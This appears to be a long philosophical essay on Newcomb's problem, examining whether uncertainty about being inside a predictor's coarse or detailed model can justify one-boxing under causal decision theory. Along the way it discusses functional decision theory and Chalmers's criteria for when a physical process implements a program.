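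Aaronson's agent deliberately lets incidental details affect his choice by counting the letters in three names from a summer camp, and Omicron can't predict him. Aaronson claims that predicting such a choice is "you-complete", which is plausible for this agent but not true of an agent who would never consult the names.

Omicron must know what each decision theory recommends and also be able to predict which one an undecided person will adopt. If she can't predict this, the person won't make her any more likely to fill the box by adopting a theory that recommends one-boxing. Her model must therefore include whatever leads the person to settle on a theory, and this may involve much more of the person than applying the theory does.

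Neal (2026) still maintains in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that nearly perfect prediction requires simulating a person's thoughts. His participants have ample time to think after the predictor fills the boxes, and they may change their minds. He also requires that nothing a participant knows, including a headache or a first inclination, should change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy. An agent who lets a headache decide, knowing that the model leaves headaches out, breaks this condition. That agent has lost their reason to trust the prediction and no longer faces Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it. An agent who ignores the headache can satisfy the condition even when the model is coarse. Neal's claim is therefore more convincing for a predictor who must predict anyone who walks in than for one who meets only people with settled rules.

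### Choosing the output of a procedure

Two decision theories build on the idea that an agent and a predictor can run the same procedure. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) represents the decision-maker as an abstract computation whose output may appear in several places at once, and the agent chooses as if it were settling that output. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a successor in which a rational agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. A functional theorist considers what would follow if the procedure gave a certain answer wherever it runs, while a causal theorist considers what would follow from one physical act.

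The predictor's representation of the agent can be a mental model, a simulation or notes on scratch paper. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the representation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, both will give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both results *subjunctively depend* on the same function, although neither calculator affects the other.

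They illustrate the theory with an agent called Fiona, who faces a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. If her procedure's output is to take one box, she will almost certainly take one box and the predictor has probably filled it, so she expects

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

If its output is to take both, she expects

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent following timeless or functional decision theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Her calculation there is the same as under evidential decision theory (EDT), but her choice can differ from EDT's when no one is modelling her. In Yudkowsky's version of the medical cases, a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a liking for chewing gum, but gum lowers the risk. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among people without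 the gene, 8 per cent of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 11 per cent of those who don't. The gene neither runs the agent's decision procedure nor represents it, so she treats the gene as fixed and chews the gum.

This makes the view narrower than one that counts anything whose output depends on the agent's, and it avoids the awkward suggestion that an agent might be its own gene test. It also excludes many ordinary ways of predicting people. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Functional decision theory seems to recommend two-boxing against this predictor, although her forecasts may be good enough to create Newcomb's problem. The critique reports Abram Demski's suggestion that functional decision theorists could accept this, but replies that the appeal of one-boxing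 never seemed to come from how the predictor worked.

The critique adds that there can't be a sharp line between prediction and mere statistics. One could gradually make something like the gene more complicated until it became a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would reverse the theory's advice. Coarse models make this objection more pressing because they can be coarse to any degree. One could remove details from a full simulation one at a time until it recorded only that the agent is Scottish.

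### Two effects at once

Fiona's calculation doesn't include a credence about where she is. She can be certain that she is the real agent and still take one box, because she is choosing what her procedure outputs both in her own head and in the predictor's model.

Cooper and colleagues contrast this with the simulation route, on which one act affects either the prediction or the payout but not both. The difference matters when the prizes are close. If the opaque box holds at most $1,500, an agent on the simulation route should take one box only if its credence in being simulated is above 0.4, because it must weight the $1,500 gain by the chance that it is simulated and the $1,000 cost by the chance that it is not. A functional theorist facing a perfect predictor counts both amounts in full, so she takes one box whatever that credence is.

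The functional theorist also doesn't need to assume that a simulated agent would care about the real one's winnings. Even if she is selfish, she can reason that *she* will leave with the million if her decision procedure outputs "take one box". This is a considerable advantage when the predictor's model is coarse, because such a model may contain nothing that could care about anyone.

The disadvantage is that she must reason about impossibilities. If her procedure leads to one-boxing, supposing that it leads to two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT is the lack of a good account of such reasoning. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a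 contradiction.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz still objects that in mathematics a false supposition implies everything, so supposing that the procedure leads to two-boxing would imply both that the box is empty and that it is full. He wonders why the agent can't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes here. That supposition may be false, but it isn't impossible.

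The simulation route avoids this difficulty because it requires only ordinary causal effects. If an agent could be located inside a coarse model, a causal theorist could take one box against Omicron without adopting a new decision theory.

### Whether the agent could be in a coarse model

The argument that an agent could be inside the predictor's model starts from how the agent reasons. Suppose it deliberates using only the payoffs, the predictor's record and its own aims. It can't tell from those steps whether they are taking place in its head or in Omicron's model. If two situations need to match only in the features the agent uses to decide, the coarse model matches, and the agent can't rule out being in it. The model lacks the agent's memory of the summer camp, but the agent wasn't going to use that memory anyway.

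The objection is that a rational agent must form its beliefs using all its evidence. An agent that leaves a fact out of a decision still knows it. A juror who disregards a confession because the judge ruled it inadmissible may vote to acquit, but she still knows that the defendant confessed. In the same way, an agent can ignore the wind when choosing a box, but it still feels the wind. If Omicron's model contains no such feeling, the agent isn't in that model.

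Unlike the argument from consciousness, this argument doesn't require that the model has no experience. A coarse model might be faintly aware of two boxes and some money, but not of any weather or a childhood, and the agent could still tell that it wasn't the model. The model might be unable to notice what it lacked, like the simulated agent without peripheral vision, but the real agent would still have its evidence.

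Neal's own approach to puzzles about location, full non-indexical conditioning, commits him to something similar. Under this approach, a person takes account of everything he knows, including every detail of memory and experience, except which person he is and what time it is now. A model that lacks most of those details isn't another person with the same evidence. The simulation Neal originally had in mind was much more detailed.

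Soares says that only the algorithm was in Omicron's model, and that the person who has felt the wind was never there. This distinction explains how Omicron can be accurate, and it also gives the person a reason to think he is outside the model.

### A gust of wind

Suppose the boxes are on a pier. A woman there follows CDT, wants the money for charity and believes she should divide her credence equally between the places where she might be. Omicron's model of her includes all of this but leaves out the weather, and she knows that it does.

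At first she thinks only about the abstract problem. There is one deliberation on the pier and one in the model, so she gives each a credence of one half and leans towards taking one box. Then a gust of wind hits her face. If she were in the model, the probability of feeling it would be zero, so by Bayes's rule her credence in being in the model falls to zero. She takes both boxes, because one-boxing would now cost the charity $1,000 and gain it nothing.

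What she finds in the opaque box depends on what the model did when it reached the corresponding step.

| What she does about the wind | What the model contains | The model's choice | Her choice | She leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | No wind | One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Treats it as proof that she is real | No wind | One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Treats it as proof that she is real | An entry for "I feel something the model lacks" | Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

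In the second row Omicron is wrong because the wind affected the decision and Omicron's model left it out. If the woman knows that Omicron is reliable with people who reason as she does, she should expect the third row. To predict correctly, Omicron needs only a marker showing that the agent has noticed something, not a simulation of the wind. The marker isn't a sensation, so the woman can still tell that she isn't in the model, unless her evidence consists of the states that drive her reasoning rather than what she feels.

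Like the woman who ruled out being an unconscious simulation, she would have done better to ignore her evidence. But once she is on the pier, ignoring the wind means acting as if her credence were still one half.

Few agents would know so exactly what a predictor had left out. Suppose the woman is only 98 per cent sure that the model lacks wind. If she started from an even split, her credence that she is the modelled agent should now be 0.02/1.02, or just under 2 per cent. One-boxing then has an expected advantage of about $18,600. Taking both boxes is justified only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the model lacks wind. The total-evidence objection therefore rules out a model that the agent knows to be coarse, but at the original stakes it has little effect on an agent who only suspects that the model is coarse.

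### What a functional theorist does with what she sees

A functional theorist on the pier can accept that the wind proves she is real and still take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a version of the problem with transparent boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. Fiona, a functional theorist, sees the million and still leaves the thousand. She uses what she sees to identify which output of her decision procedure she is choosing, here the output for two full boxes, and not to work out what each act would bring her. She expects about $990,000 if that output is to take one box and about $11,000 if it is to take both, because the predictor would then probably have left the second box empty.

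Schwarz finds this advice insane because the agent can already see the million, so what the box would have contained if the theory recommended something else is irrelevant. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. Functional decision theory may advise against paying because people who are known not to pay are rarely blackmailed, but this person is already being blackmailed. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has a harsher case, in which an agent sees a live bomb in one box and can take the other, empty box for $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left a note saying she predicted that the agent would pay. Functional decision theory recommends taking the box with the bomb, because if the agent's decision procedure selected that box, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there.

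A reader of Schwarz's post passed on a defence that sounds like the simulation proposal. The person being blackmailed might be a merely hypothetical version of the real one, and the decision whether to pay would determine whether they are real or hypothetical. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The wind example supports the same point, and his answer is a good reply to anyone who defends functional decision theory by saying that the agent might be somewhere else. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't need that defence, because they describe the hypothetical situations that Fiona compares as tools for choosing, not as beliefs about the world. The remaining disagreement is about which suppositions should guide a choice, and Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

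The wind causes another problem for functional decision theory. In the equation that defines the theory, the procedure's inputs include everything the agent has observed. The woman on the pier is therefore choosing the output for observations that include the wind, while Omicron worked out the output for observations that don't. Strictly speaking, these are two different outputs, and the woman has a reason to take one box only if changing her output would also change the one Omicron worked out. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with Levinstein, acknowledges that a full statement of the theory requires a notion of similarity.

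Such a notion would have to answer Schwarz's question of whether an agent, when supposing that the theory recommends a different act in one problem, may hold fixed what it recommends in another. If the woman holds fixed the theory's recommendation in the windless problem, the coarse model gives her no reason to take one box. If she lets all the recommendations vary together, she may choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. A reader of Soares's notes suggested drawing the boundary around the common knowledge that the agent and the predictor have about each other. This would put the payoffs inside the boundary and the wind outside, but what counted as the agent's procedure would change from one predictor to the next.

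Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. Children would make the man miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. Schwarz concludes that the theory tells him to have children. Another reader objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, because the father's existence didn't depend on it as the son's does. Schwarz replied that the son needs only some reason to think it was the same. If the standard of similarity is loose enough to count Omicron's windless model as a run of the woman's procedure, it might also count the father's deliberation as a run of his son's.

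## The view that uncertainty about being the model settles nothing

Functional decision theorists don't need to ask whether they might be in the predictor's model. Some others dismiss the question because they think the wording of Newcomb's problem places the agent in front of real boxes. Carlsmith thinks one-boxing is right, but not because the agent might be simulated.

### Whether the wording answers the question

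*Newcomb's Problem* (AdamBell, 2010), a forum post, presents the problem as a failure of CDT. A reader objected that CDT gives the right answer once the agent allows that it may be a simulation. AdamBell compared this to a way of dodging the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill three people unless someone diverts it towards one. People say they would shout to the three to get off the track, and when told that the three are too far away, they say they would run closer first. AdamBell thought the reader was doing much the same thing, changing the details of the story to remove the difficult choice.

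But a description can be true of someone who doesn't know it. Perry was the shopper with the torn sack before he realized it. Whoever tells the story of Newcomb's problem knows the agent is real, but the agent has only its own evidence. If the predictor has run an exact simulation, the simulated agent believes it has heard the same story about real boxes.

A stricter version of the problem could stipulate that the agent *knows* it is real. That rules out being in the model, but the rest of the story has to leave the agent some way of knowing. For example, when O'Leary wakes in the trunk of his car, he can't tell whether it is 1:00 or 2:00. We could give him a luminous watch, but we couldn't just add that he knows it is 1:00 and change nothing else. An externalist might accept even that, but for anyone else the easiest way to let the agent know it is real is to have a predictor who doesn't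 simulate anybody.

AdamBell suggested that an honest predictor could tell the agent that it is the real person and that the simulation is over. Another reader pointed out that an honest predictor couldn't have told the simulated agent the same thing, so the simulation took place in different circumstances. The announcement could then make the forecast wrong, like the writing on Carlsmith's wall. If the predictor instead makes the announcement to both agents, it is false for the simulated one, and neither can rely on it. The predictor could honestly tell both that either this is a simulation or the forecast is complete, but that would leave the agent as unsure as before.

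In another forum exchange, about the version with transparent boxes that Fiona faced, the original poster argued that if the predictor is perfect and you see a full box, you are bound to take only that box, so the problem, read literally, leaves you nothing to decide. A reader answered with a short computer program in which the predictor shows a simulated full box to a simulation of the agent, finds that the simulation takes both boxes, and leaves the real box empty, so two-boxing is consistent with the rules. The poster replied that the program treats "you see a full box" as meaning "you or a simulation of you sees a full box". He accepted that reading but thought it was a convention that people ought to justify, and the reader agreed that they had no real dispute.

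If the predictor is perfect, someone who always takes both boxes will never see a full box in reality. So if "you" can only mean the real agent, "you see a full box" can't be true of her. But if she sees the million, knows that the predictor works by perfect simulation, and is sure she will take both boxes, she should conclude that she is the simulated agent.

The wider reading doesn't by itself imply that the agent could be located inside the model. The author who accepted it thought it was confused to say that the agent could be in the simulation, because a predictor may need to simulate only the parts of a mind that make the decision. He also said that he was describing the case as an outside observer would, and wasn't claiming that the agent could tell whether it was in the simulation. His example was a CD sold with a forged Michael Jackson autograph. Even if the forgery matches a real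 signature atom for atom, Jackson didn't sign it. That is true, but it doesn't help a collector who knows that such forgeries exist work out whether she has bought one.

### Predictors that run no model

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith objects that one-boxing doesn't obviously depend on the possibility that the agent is the predictor's model. The predictor might instead use the agent's genes, a study of many similar people, or some unknown method.

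Readers of the post *Newcomb's Problem* suggested several such predictors. One was James Omega, a man with funding from philosophy departments who watches each subject for a day before making his forecast. He has done this 300 times without an error. By Laplace's rule for estimating a probability from past successes, his chance of being right next time is 301/302. One reader said he could beat chance with members of the forum just by looking up what they had written about the problem. Even if he were right only 55 per cent of the time, one-boxing would be worth $550,000 under EDT, and two-boxing $451,000.

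*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator, but the argument depends on an agent who might try to outwit the predictor. Most people don't try, and some choices are easy to foresee without following much of the agent's thinking. A forum commenter gave the example of a cannonball flying towards a giant tub of jello. Nobody has to calculate its path to know where it will end up. Similarly, if all of an agent's likely trains of thought lead to one-boxing, a predictor doesn't need to know which one the agent will follow.

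The reader who had defended CDT under AdamBell's post also had to address the case of a psychologist who is right 99 per cent of the time. He thought she was probably simulating him in her head, since that was how he predicted other people. His critic replied that an imagined copy might never wonder whether it was a copy, might conclude that it was one, might conclude that it wasn't, or might be unable to tell. The critic said only a copy that couldn't tell would give the real person any reason to doubt that he was the real one. The defender said he would wonder whether he was a copy, so a copy that didn't wonder would be a poor guide to what he would do.

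The critic then suggested that the psychologist might simply sort people by type. Ordinary causal theorists take both boxes, and causal theorists who think they may be simulated take one. The defender admitted this was possible, but thought mental simulation more likely. If the critic is right, the psychologist can predict the defender's choice from his belief that she might be simulating him, without actually simulating him. He takes one box and finds the million, although there was never a model he could have been in.

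His doubt might still be reasonable if he doesn't know her method. At the original stakes, even a 1 per cent chance that she simulated him is enough to justify one-boxing, so the existence of other methods matters only if he is nearly certain she used one of them.

### Whether the predictor's method should matter

One reader of *Newcomb's Problem* asked whether the right choice should depend on the predictor's method at all. He seemed to prefer a theory that recommends one-boxing without further enquiry to one that calls the problem underspecified. Another reader agreed, except when the predictor bases its prediction on hair colour.

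That exception is justified even for an evidential theorist. Suppose a woman knows that her hair is red and that the predictor fills the box only for redheads. However well hair colour predicts people's choices in general, her own choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT tells her to take both boxes.

An excellent record of prediction isn't enough either. Another reader, Jimrandomh, had offered about 20 people a version of the problem with real boxes and prizes of one quarter and four quarters. He prepared the boxes before he knew who would be choosing, and almost everyone took one box. If he had put the four quarters in the opaque box every time, his forecasts would nearly always have been right. But anyone who took one box would have given up 25 cents for nothing, and EDT would have advised anyone who knew how he had filled the boxes to take both.

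An evidential theorist therefore also has to ask about the predictor's method, to find out whether her choice is still evidence about the forecast. A causal theorist asks whether she might be in the model. The simulation proposal's advice changes from one predictor to another, but this is not a weakness special to that proposal.

### Genes, other people and the agent's own past

Suppose the predictor uses a gene test and the agent doesn't know the result. If being in the model requires an indistinguishable duplicate or a conscious simulation, the agent can't be in the test, and a functional theorist treats the gene as fixed. Only the view that counts anything whose output depends on the agent's output as a possible location lets the agent give some credence to being the test result.

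In this case, the objection does show that the agent is located only in front of the boxes, unless the broadest view is correct. It doesn't follow that CDT gives bad advice here, since the gene test resembles the medical cases. Carlsmith discusses a lesion that causes both smoking and death, although smoking itself is harmless. He thinks EDT can recommend smoking if the agent notices the desire through which the lesion works, because the agent has already learned the bad news from the desire. But he allows that EDT gives intuitively wrong advice in some versions where the agent doesn't notice the influence. A gene that secretly affects which box people take is close to those versions, so it is a weak example for showing that one-boxing is right without a model.

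A record of what similar people chose is like the gene test in these respects. The agent's own past choices are different, because the agent made them and they influenced the forecast. Someone who expects to meet the predictor again has an ordinary causal reason to take one box now. A reader of *Newcomb's Problem* told a story about a boy whom people thought was stupid because he always chose a nickel over a dime. When a man explained that the dime was worth more, the boy answered that he had made seven nickels that month, implying that people kept making the offer because he took the nickel.

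The boy's strategy stops making sense once he knows that an offer is the last. But suppose a woman will face the boxes twice, won't remember the first occasion on the second, and can't tell them apart. The predictor bases the second forecast on her first choice. If she gives credence 0.5 to this being the first occasion, CDT values one-boxing over two-boxing by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,000.

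She loses the $1,000 on either occasion, since the boxes are real both times. Even a selfish agent has this reason to take one box, because the million would be hers. The predictor has no model of her, but on the strictest view she still has two possible locations, one in her own past. A functional theorist would take one box even if she knew it was the second occasion, provided her earlier choice came from the same decision procedure.

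### Twins who know which one they are

Carlsmith's main case against CDT is his prisoner's dilemma with the million and the thousand, but without the hats, and it involves no predictor. The twins are perfect copies of a deterministic AI system with identical inputs, and each cares only about its own money. They are certain to make the same choice, so each gets $1,000,000 if they send the money and $1,000 if they don't.

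Neither copy can tell which one it is, but under CDT this doesn't matter. Whichever it is, its choice has no causal effect on what it receives from the other copy, and it will be $1,000 richer if it keeps the money. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the simulated agent's choice causally affects the real agent's prize.

Carlsmith points out that the proposal also fails for selfish agents in Newcomb's problem itself. The twins' case also depends on their selfishness. If both wanted the money for the same hospital, under CDT each would send the million, because a million is more than a thousand.

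The blue and red hats remove any doubt about which twin is which. Carlsmith then imagines a larger difference, in which the authorities have altered one twin's values during the copying, so that one wants to create flourishing utopias and the other wants to make paperclips. He thinks each should still cooperate if their choices are correlated closely enough and cooperation is valuable enough. In the version with money, the correlation can be very weak. If *r* is the amount by which sending the million raises the probability that the other twin has sent it too, EDT recommends sending it when

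*r* × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

so *r* need only exceed 0.001. Some differences could still reduce the correlation. Carlsmith mentions a light that tells one twin that the other has already chosen, which might make that twin start reasoning like a causal theorist.

A twin who can see its own blue hat knows that it isn't the twin in red. If it should cooperate anyway, the reason must be something other than uncertainty about which twin it is. This is a strong objection to using the simulation proposal as a general defence of CDT, but it isn't evidence that an agent facing Newcomb's boxes can rule out being in the predictor's model. A committed causal theorist may also reply that the twins should both keep the thousand.

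### Trial runs with play money

Carlsmith also says he finds one-boxing persuasive for a reason other than doubt about being simulated. Following the philosopher Gary Drescher, he imagines an agent that can play Newcomb's problem with Monopoly money as often as it likes before the real choice. The agent tries lunging for the second box at the last moment, deceiving itself, hitting itself on the head and taking hallucinogens, but the opaque box always holds a million when it takes only that box and nothing when it takes both. Eventually it feels able to decide what the predictor has already done. By the time the real money appears, it knows from experience what each choice leads to, and Carlsmith thinks this conviction would lead him to take one box.

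He concedes that the argument works much better when the predictor has a very detailed model, because people playing for toy money can choose arbitrarily. The trials are therefore most convincing when the predictor is most likely to have a model that the agent could be in.

They may even be evidence of such a model. Suppose an agent starts out 1 per cent confident that the predictor uses full simulations, and thinks that otherwise the predictor would be right only half the time about choices that depend on something like the number of letters in a sentence. After ten correct forecasts of that kind, the odds in favour of simulation rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91 per cent. If the predictor uses the same method for the real choice, and the agent thinks that, if there is a simulation, it is equally likely to be the simulated agent or the real one, it should be about 46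 per cent confident that it is simulated. The agent might instead suspect a trick, such as the predictor filling the box after seeing the choice, but then it has an even simpler causal reason to take one box.

If the predictor is accurate only when real money is at stake, the trials will go less well. Carlsmith would still take one box, because he cares about how closely the forecast matches the choice under the real incentives. But he is then relying on the correlation alone, which causal theorists do not accept as a reason. Other people can also have different reasons from Carlsmith's. A causal theorist who feels no power over the past can take one box solely because she thinks the predictor may have simulated her.

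## What makes a physical process a run of the agent

A causal decision theorist who takes one box because the predictor may have simulated her assumes that such a simulation would go through her deliberation. Physically, though, the computer running it contains only changing voltages. Any view that counts some models as runs of the agent needs a rule for when such changes amount to a run, and the most obvious rule counts far too many processes as runs.

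### The rock that runs every program

The obvious rule is that a physical system runs a program if we can match its states, in order, to the program's states. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, by this standard, every ordinary object runs every program. Chalmers (1996) sets out and answers Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose one alternates between two states, A and B. Now consider a rock. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call its conditions in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 *s*₁ to *s*₇. If A stands for "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B for "*s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. A longer list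 of conditions would match the rock to any other automaton, including one that describes the agent's deliberation in front of the boxes.

If Putnam is right, a predictor who looks up a gene runs the agent as much as one who simulates it, because the computer that looks up the gene also goes through a series of states, and some mapping turns that series into the agent's deliberation.

Chalmers replies that under Putnam's mapping, the rock reproduces only a *trace*, the series of states from a single run. To run a program, a system must be such that whenever it was in one state, it *would* go into the right next state. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that the mapping doesn't cover. The program may also have rules for states that never come up in that run, and something in the rock has to follow those rules too.

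This requirement isn't enough by itself. Most objects contain something that moves reliably through a series of states, like a clock, and something that stays wherever it is put, like a dial. Chalmers shows that any such object runs every automaton that takes no inputs. Each dial setting has its own series of clock states, which one can match to the automaton's run from a different starting state. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

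Adding inputs helps only partly. A system that keeps a list of everything it has received is never in the same state after two different series of inputs, so it has plenty of distinct states to match to an automaton's states. If it also has a dial, it runs every automaton that gives the same outputs. A device of this kind that answers 0 to everything would then be running a program that tests whether each number is prime and answers 0 either way.

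Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have parts, as a brain's state consists of the states of its neurons. He calls them *combinatorial-state automata*. A physical system runs one if

- each part of the automaton's state corresponds to a separate region of the system, and the states of that region map to the states of that part; and
- for every transition in the program, if the system were in the matching states and received the matching input, this would cause it to go into the right next states and produce the right output.

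The second condition covers combinations of states that never occur. Neither a rock nor the device that answers 0 can meet it.

Chalmers admits that his definition still lets in some false cases. If each part of a system records the whole previous state of every part, one can match the system to any program. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. No such system could exist for long, but Chalmers would like to exclude it in principle, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. The definition may also be too strict, because computers with virtual memory move data around, so a part of the program may have no fixed region.

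Others doubt that it can matter what a system would have done. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a finite period every open system reproduces the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers himself mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a part of the system that is idle at the time. Some claims about what the system would have done then become false, but it is hard to believe that its experience has changed.

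That is a good objection to using Chalmers's definition as a test for consciousness. It has less force in Newcomb's problem, because a causal theorist has to compare what would happen if she took one box with what would happen if she took both. She can't make that comparison for a process that could only have gone one way, so nothing in such a process could be making her choice.

The definition allows a system to run more than one program. Shagrir argues that theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to run several complex automata at once, and so perhaps to have several minds. Chalmers accepts this for a computer that runs two programs. The agent could therefore be in the predictor's computer even if that computer were also running another agent.

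### Recordings, tables, proofs and ciphers

Predictors could use several methods that fall between a simulation and a gene test. Leaving aside whether any of them would be conscious, we can use Chalmers's definition to help sort them.

Suppose the predictor simulated the agent last year and recorded every state of the simulation. Today the predictor plays the recording, reads off the choice at the end and fills the box. The states come in the right order, but none of them causes the next, so altering one frame would not change the following one. The replay therefore fails the test, as Chalmers thinks a videotape of his own life would. The agent should conclude that it might be in last year's simulation, where its choice determined what was recorded.

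Someone who insists that the replay is a location too has no reason to choose differently. The recording already fixes the act in the replay, so an agent there can't affect the box. If the agent gives credence 1/3 to being real, 1/3 to being in the original simulation and 1/3 to being in the replay, one-boxing is ahead by

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 1/3 × $1,000 = $333,000.

The replay makes the agent less confident that it is real, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two locations where its choice makes a difference.

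A lookup table is harder to classify. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table, which has an entry for every series of remarks the machine might hear. Unlike a recording, the table would also have given the right answers if other questions had been asked. It may meet Chalmers's definition for automata without parts, though he is unsure because any real table is finite. It fails his definition for automata with parts, because looking up an entry involves none of the interactions among parts in the agent's mind. A behaviourist test like Oesterheld's would still count the table as a run of the agent.

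But if the table's maker ran a full simulation to fill in each entry, the agent could be located in one of those earlier simulations. The simulated choice determines the entry, which determines the forecast and therefore what is in the box, so the agent has the same causal reason to take one box as before. The delay makes no difference, because Elga's principle covers people who live at different times. A table with a million entries doesn't give the agent a million possible locations, because most of the entries concern other situations, and an agent looking at two boxes can tell that it isn't in those.

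If the maker filled in the table from survey or genetic data, the agent was never run. The same is true if the maker guessed and happened to be right, but then the agent had no reason to trust the table. An agent who knows only that the predictor uses a reliable table should therefore consider how likely it is that someone made the table by simulation. As with any predictor whose method is unknown, a small chance is enough at the original stakes.

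A predictor who has the agent's program might instead prove what the program will do. For example, anyone who reads the last line of the program that tests for primes and always answers 0 can prove its answer without testing any numbers. Similarly, an agent's program might weigh the arguments for an hour and then return "one box" whatever the result. A short proof that it will return "one box" reproduces none of the weighing, so the proof fails Chalmers's test, and the agent should give no credence to being in it.

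Some proofs follow the program much more closely. Each line might give the program's complete state after one more step, with the prover deriving it from the line before. If an earlier line had been different, the later ones would have been different too, in the way the program requires. Writing such a proof is a way of running the program, even with pencil and paper. Chalmers takes this view of John Searle's Chinese room, where a man works through a program by hand, and holds that the marks on the paper have a causal structure distinct from the one in the man's brain. Once written, the proof is only a recording of that run. Most real proofs would skip some parts of the program and work through others, and the agent can be in such a proof only if the proof works through the part that matters to the choice.

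Finally, the predictor might run the simulation in encrypted form. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, so the computer's states look like noise to anyone without the key. If the predictor encrypts each part of the simulated agent's state separately, the simulation passes Chalmers's test, because the key gives the mapping, each part has its own region, and a change to one encrypted part would have the right effect on the others. If the encryption spreads each part across the whole memory, the simulation fails the condition about separate regions, which Chalmers suspects is too strict.

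A long enough key would do what Putnam's mapping did for the rock. If the key can be as long as the message, you can turn any scrambled text into any message of the same length by choosing the right key. But a short key, chosen before the simulation begins, can't contain the agent's deliberation, so the computer has to carry out the steps itself.

Chalmers requires only that a suitable mapping exist, whether or not anybody knows it. Destroying the key would therefore not remove the agent from the simulation, but it would stop the predictor from reading the result, so the simulated choice could not affect the box. An agent should treat an encrypted simulation like any other as long as the forecast depends on it.

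### Finding oneself in a physical world

Chalmers's test takes a program and a physical system as given, but the agent in front of the boxes starts with its own observations and has to work out which processes might be producing them. To do this, it needs a phenomenological bridge, also called a *bridge hypothesis*, because physical descriptions include particles and voltages but not "what I am seeing now".

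Rob Bensinger explains the problem in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a forum post about how an artificial reasoner could learn about a world that contains it. His example is a reasoner called Cai, who believes that it is the centre tile of a three-by-three grid. Each tile is black, white or grey, and Cai sees only the four tiles next to it, which appear to it as colours. It has seen

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY,

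where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Each group gives the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

On one hypothesis, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. This bridge is simple, but Cai needs complicated laws to explain why the northern tile turned black in the third group and white again in the fourth. The rival hypothesis has very simple laws, under which neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else changes. Its bridge is more complicated, because grey tiles to the north look the same as black ones. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours later.

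Cai therefore has to weigh the simplicity of the laws against the simplicity of the bridge. Bensinger points out that if Cai allows any bridge, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some complex experience. This is the same problem as Putnam's rock, but from the agent's point of view. If Cai insists on the simplest bridge, it will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped like its own mental states.

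An agent who applied this to Newcomb's problem would compare two bridges, one leading to a brain in front of the boxes and one to the predictor's computer. Suppose the agent halves the probability of a bridge for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the bridge to the computer takes nine more bits than the bridge to the brain, the odds are 512 to 1 that the agent is real, and CDT still recommends one-boxing at the original stakes. With ten more bits, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. The bridge to an encrypted simulation has to include the key, so a 128-bit key would make the odds more than 10³⁸ to 1 that the agent is real, unless the predictor had stored the key somewhere the bridge could point to.

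This method is fragile because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and changing the language can easily add or remove ten bits. The method also makes the agent dismiss an encrypted simulation that goes through every step of the agent's reasoning, only because the simulation is hard to read.

### A criterion for which programs are running

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to do without bridge hypotheses because, they argue, these hypotheses give the reasoner's own point of view a special place in nature. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. If the robot describes the world in terms of its pixels, "physics changes when every pixel goes black" takes only a few more words than ordinary physics, so the robot has to take the idea seriously. The same idea is far more complicated when described in terms of particles, because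 a camera is an intricate object that plays no part in the basic laws.

Their agent describes the world impersonally and then searches the description for its own program. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes an agent checking whether a theory predicts that it will see a red room. The agent supposes first that its program, given a red room as input, outputs "raise the left hand", and then that it outputs "raise the right hand" instead. If the theory implies that the physical world would differ between the two cases, it implies that the world is running the program on that input, so the agent should expect to see a red room.

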